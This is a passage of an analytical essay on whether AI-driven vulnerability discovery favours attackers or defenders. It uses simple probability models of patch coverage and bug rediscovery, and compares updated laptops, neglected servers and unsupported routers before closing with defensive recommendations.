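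AI probably removes more vulnerabilities from the kernels of the main operating systems than it currently adds. Reviewers limit how much new code gets in, while AI searches can find mistakes made over several decades. In the OpenBSD study, 61% of the code was still unchanged after 7.5 years, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study began. In small programs that people build with AI and release without review, AI could easily add more vulnerabilities than it removes. An attacker who gets onto a machine through one of these programs then needs only a local exploit.

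### How much defenders have to fix

Suppose defenders have fixed a share *f* of the exploitable vulnerabilities in a system, and an attacker has independently found *k* of them at random. Each one the attacker found has a probability *f* of already being fixed, so the chance that at least one still works is about 1 − *f*ᵏ. The last column shows how the cost of a working exploit rises if it was $1,279 before any fixes.

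| Share fixed | Chance with 10 finds | Chance with 100 finds | Average cost of a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Almost 100% | $12,790 |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | $127,900 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | $1,279,000 |

If defenders have fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities in an operating system, an attacker who finds ten still has about a two-in-three chance that at least one is unfixed. Fixing another 9% lowers that chance to about one in ten, a much bigger drop than from any earlier 9%. But if AI lets the attacker find 100 vulnerabilities instead of ten, the defenders need to fix 99.9% to keep the chance that low.

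An attacker who searches only the latest version won't find flaws that have already been fixed, but will find the remaining ones more slowly. Once nine tenths of the flaws are fixed, each find takes roughly ten times as much searching, so its cost rises by a similar factor.

A second barrier, such as a virtual machine, helps less when attackers can combine any flaw in one barrier with any flaw in the other. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in both the kernel and the software that separates the virtual machines, and an attacker has found ten flaws in each. The chance that at least one of the ten still works is about 65% for each barrier, so the chance of having a working flaw in both is about 42%. If each flaw could be used only with one particular flaw in the other barrier, the chance of having a working pair would be about 10%.

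### When both sides find the same flaws

If attackers and defenders use similar models, it is a poor assumption that attackers find flaws at random. Suppose defenders search first and fix 80% of the flaws an attacker later finds. If they have also fixed 90% of the remaining 20%, each flaw the attacker finds has only a 2% chance of working. Ten finds then give the attacker an 18% chance of having at least one that works, compared with 65% if the finds were random.

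People have long disagreed about how often attackers and defenders find the same bugs. When a reader, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected on a mailing list that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied that the question needed more study. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by the researcher Katie Moussouris in which the bugs attackers and defenders find overlap by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. The low rediscovery rate reported by RAND also suggests that human experts seldom find the same zero-days.

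AI models may find the same bugs as each other more often than people do. Anthropic had to give its agents different files to stop them from repeatedly finding the same bug, and five parties found the type confusion that Calif used. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might produce more similar results than people do, and that this would favour defenders.

The benefit depends on who searches first and how quickly flaws are fixed. If both sides find a flaw on Monday and the fix takes three months, the attacker has three months to use it. Attackers can also look for flaws that the defenders' model misses by using a different model, better instructions or an expert's idea, such as the one behind Copy Fail. If half of the flaws an attacker finds are of a kind that the defenders' tools never detect, a set of ten will almost certainly include one that still works, even if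 defenders have fixed 90% of the other half. Defenders would therefore do better to search with several different models than to run the same one repeatedly.

### An updated laptop, a neglected server and a device without updates

A vendor may have fixed 99% of the known flaws in a system, but a machine benefits only from the fixes its owner has installed.

| | Updated laptop | Neglected server | Device without updates |
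|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A flaw without a fix, or a very recent one | Any flaw fixed since the last update | Any flaw found since support ended |
| Effect of defenders finding more flaws | Fewer remain | More hints for attackers until the owner updates | More hints for attackers, with no fix to come |
| Likely shift | Towards attackers now, probably towards defenders later | Towards attackers until the owner updates | Towards attackers |

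An attacker who wants to break into an updated laptop usually needs a zero-day, and these have become cheaper. DeSouza expects groups that used to save them for a few valuable targets to start using them in mass attacks. But an exploit used on 100,000 laptops soon attracts attention, and the vendor can patch most of them within days. Searching for flaws before release should also make new zero-days harder to find. Laptop owners still face a period of risk each time a stronger model makes more flaws findable, especially if attackers get a similar model before the vendor finishes its repairs.

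Suppose a vendor fixes 20 flaws a month that could give root access, and a neglected server is six months behind on updates. Attackers can then choose from 120 known flaws instead of searching at random. If they can exploit the same share as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's Windows test, 8 out of 21, they have about 46 ways to get root once they are on the machine. Many neglected servers were easy to attack before AI, because people had already published exploits for some of the old flaws. AI increases the number of usable exploits and makes it worthwhile to attack servers that criminals used to ignore. But the owner can fix all 120 flaws in one night by installing the latest update, which normally includes the earlier fixes.

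Nobody can do that for a router whose maker has stopped supporting it. If the router runs an old version of Linux, a fix for the current version may reveal a flaw that the router will always have. The defenders' searches for flaws then give attackers more ways into the router, even as they make the laptop safer. Carlini and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance what they will do when someone reports a critical flaw in such a product. DeSouza recommends blocking network devices from making unnecessary outbound connections and investigating any that try. These measures can work, but each owner has to pay for them separately, while an attacker can use the same exploit on every router of that model.
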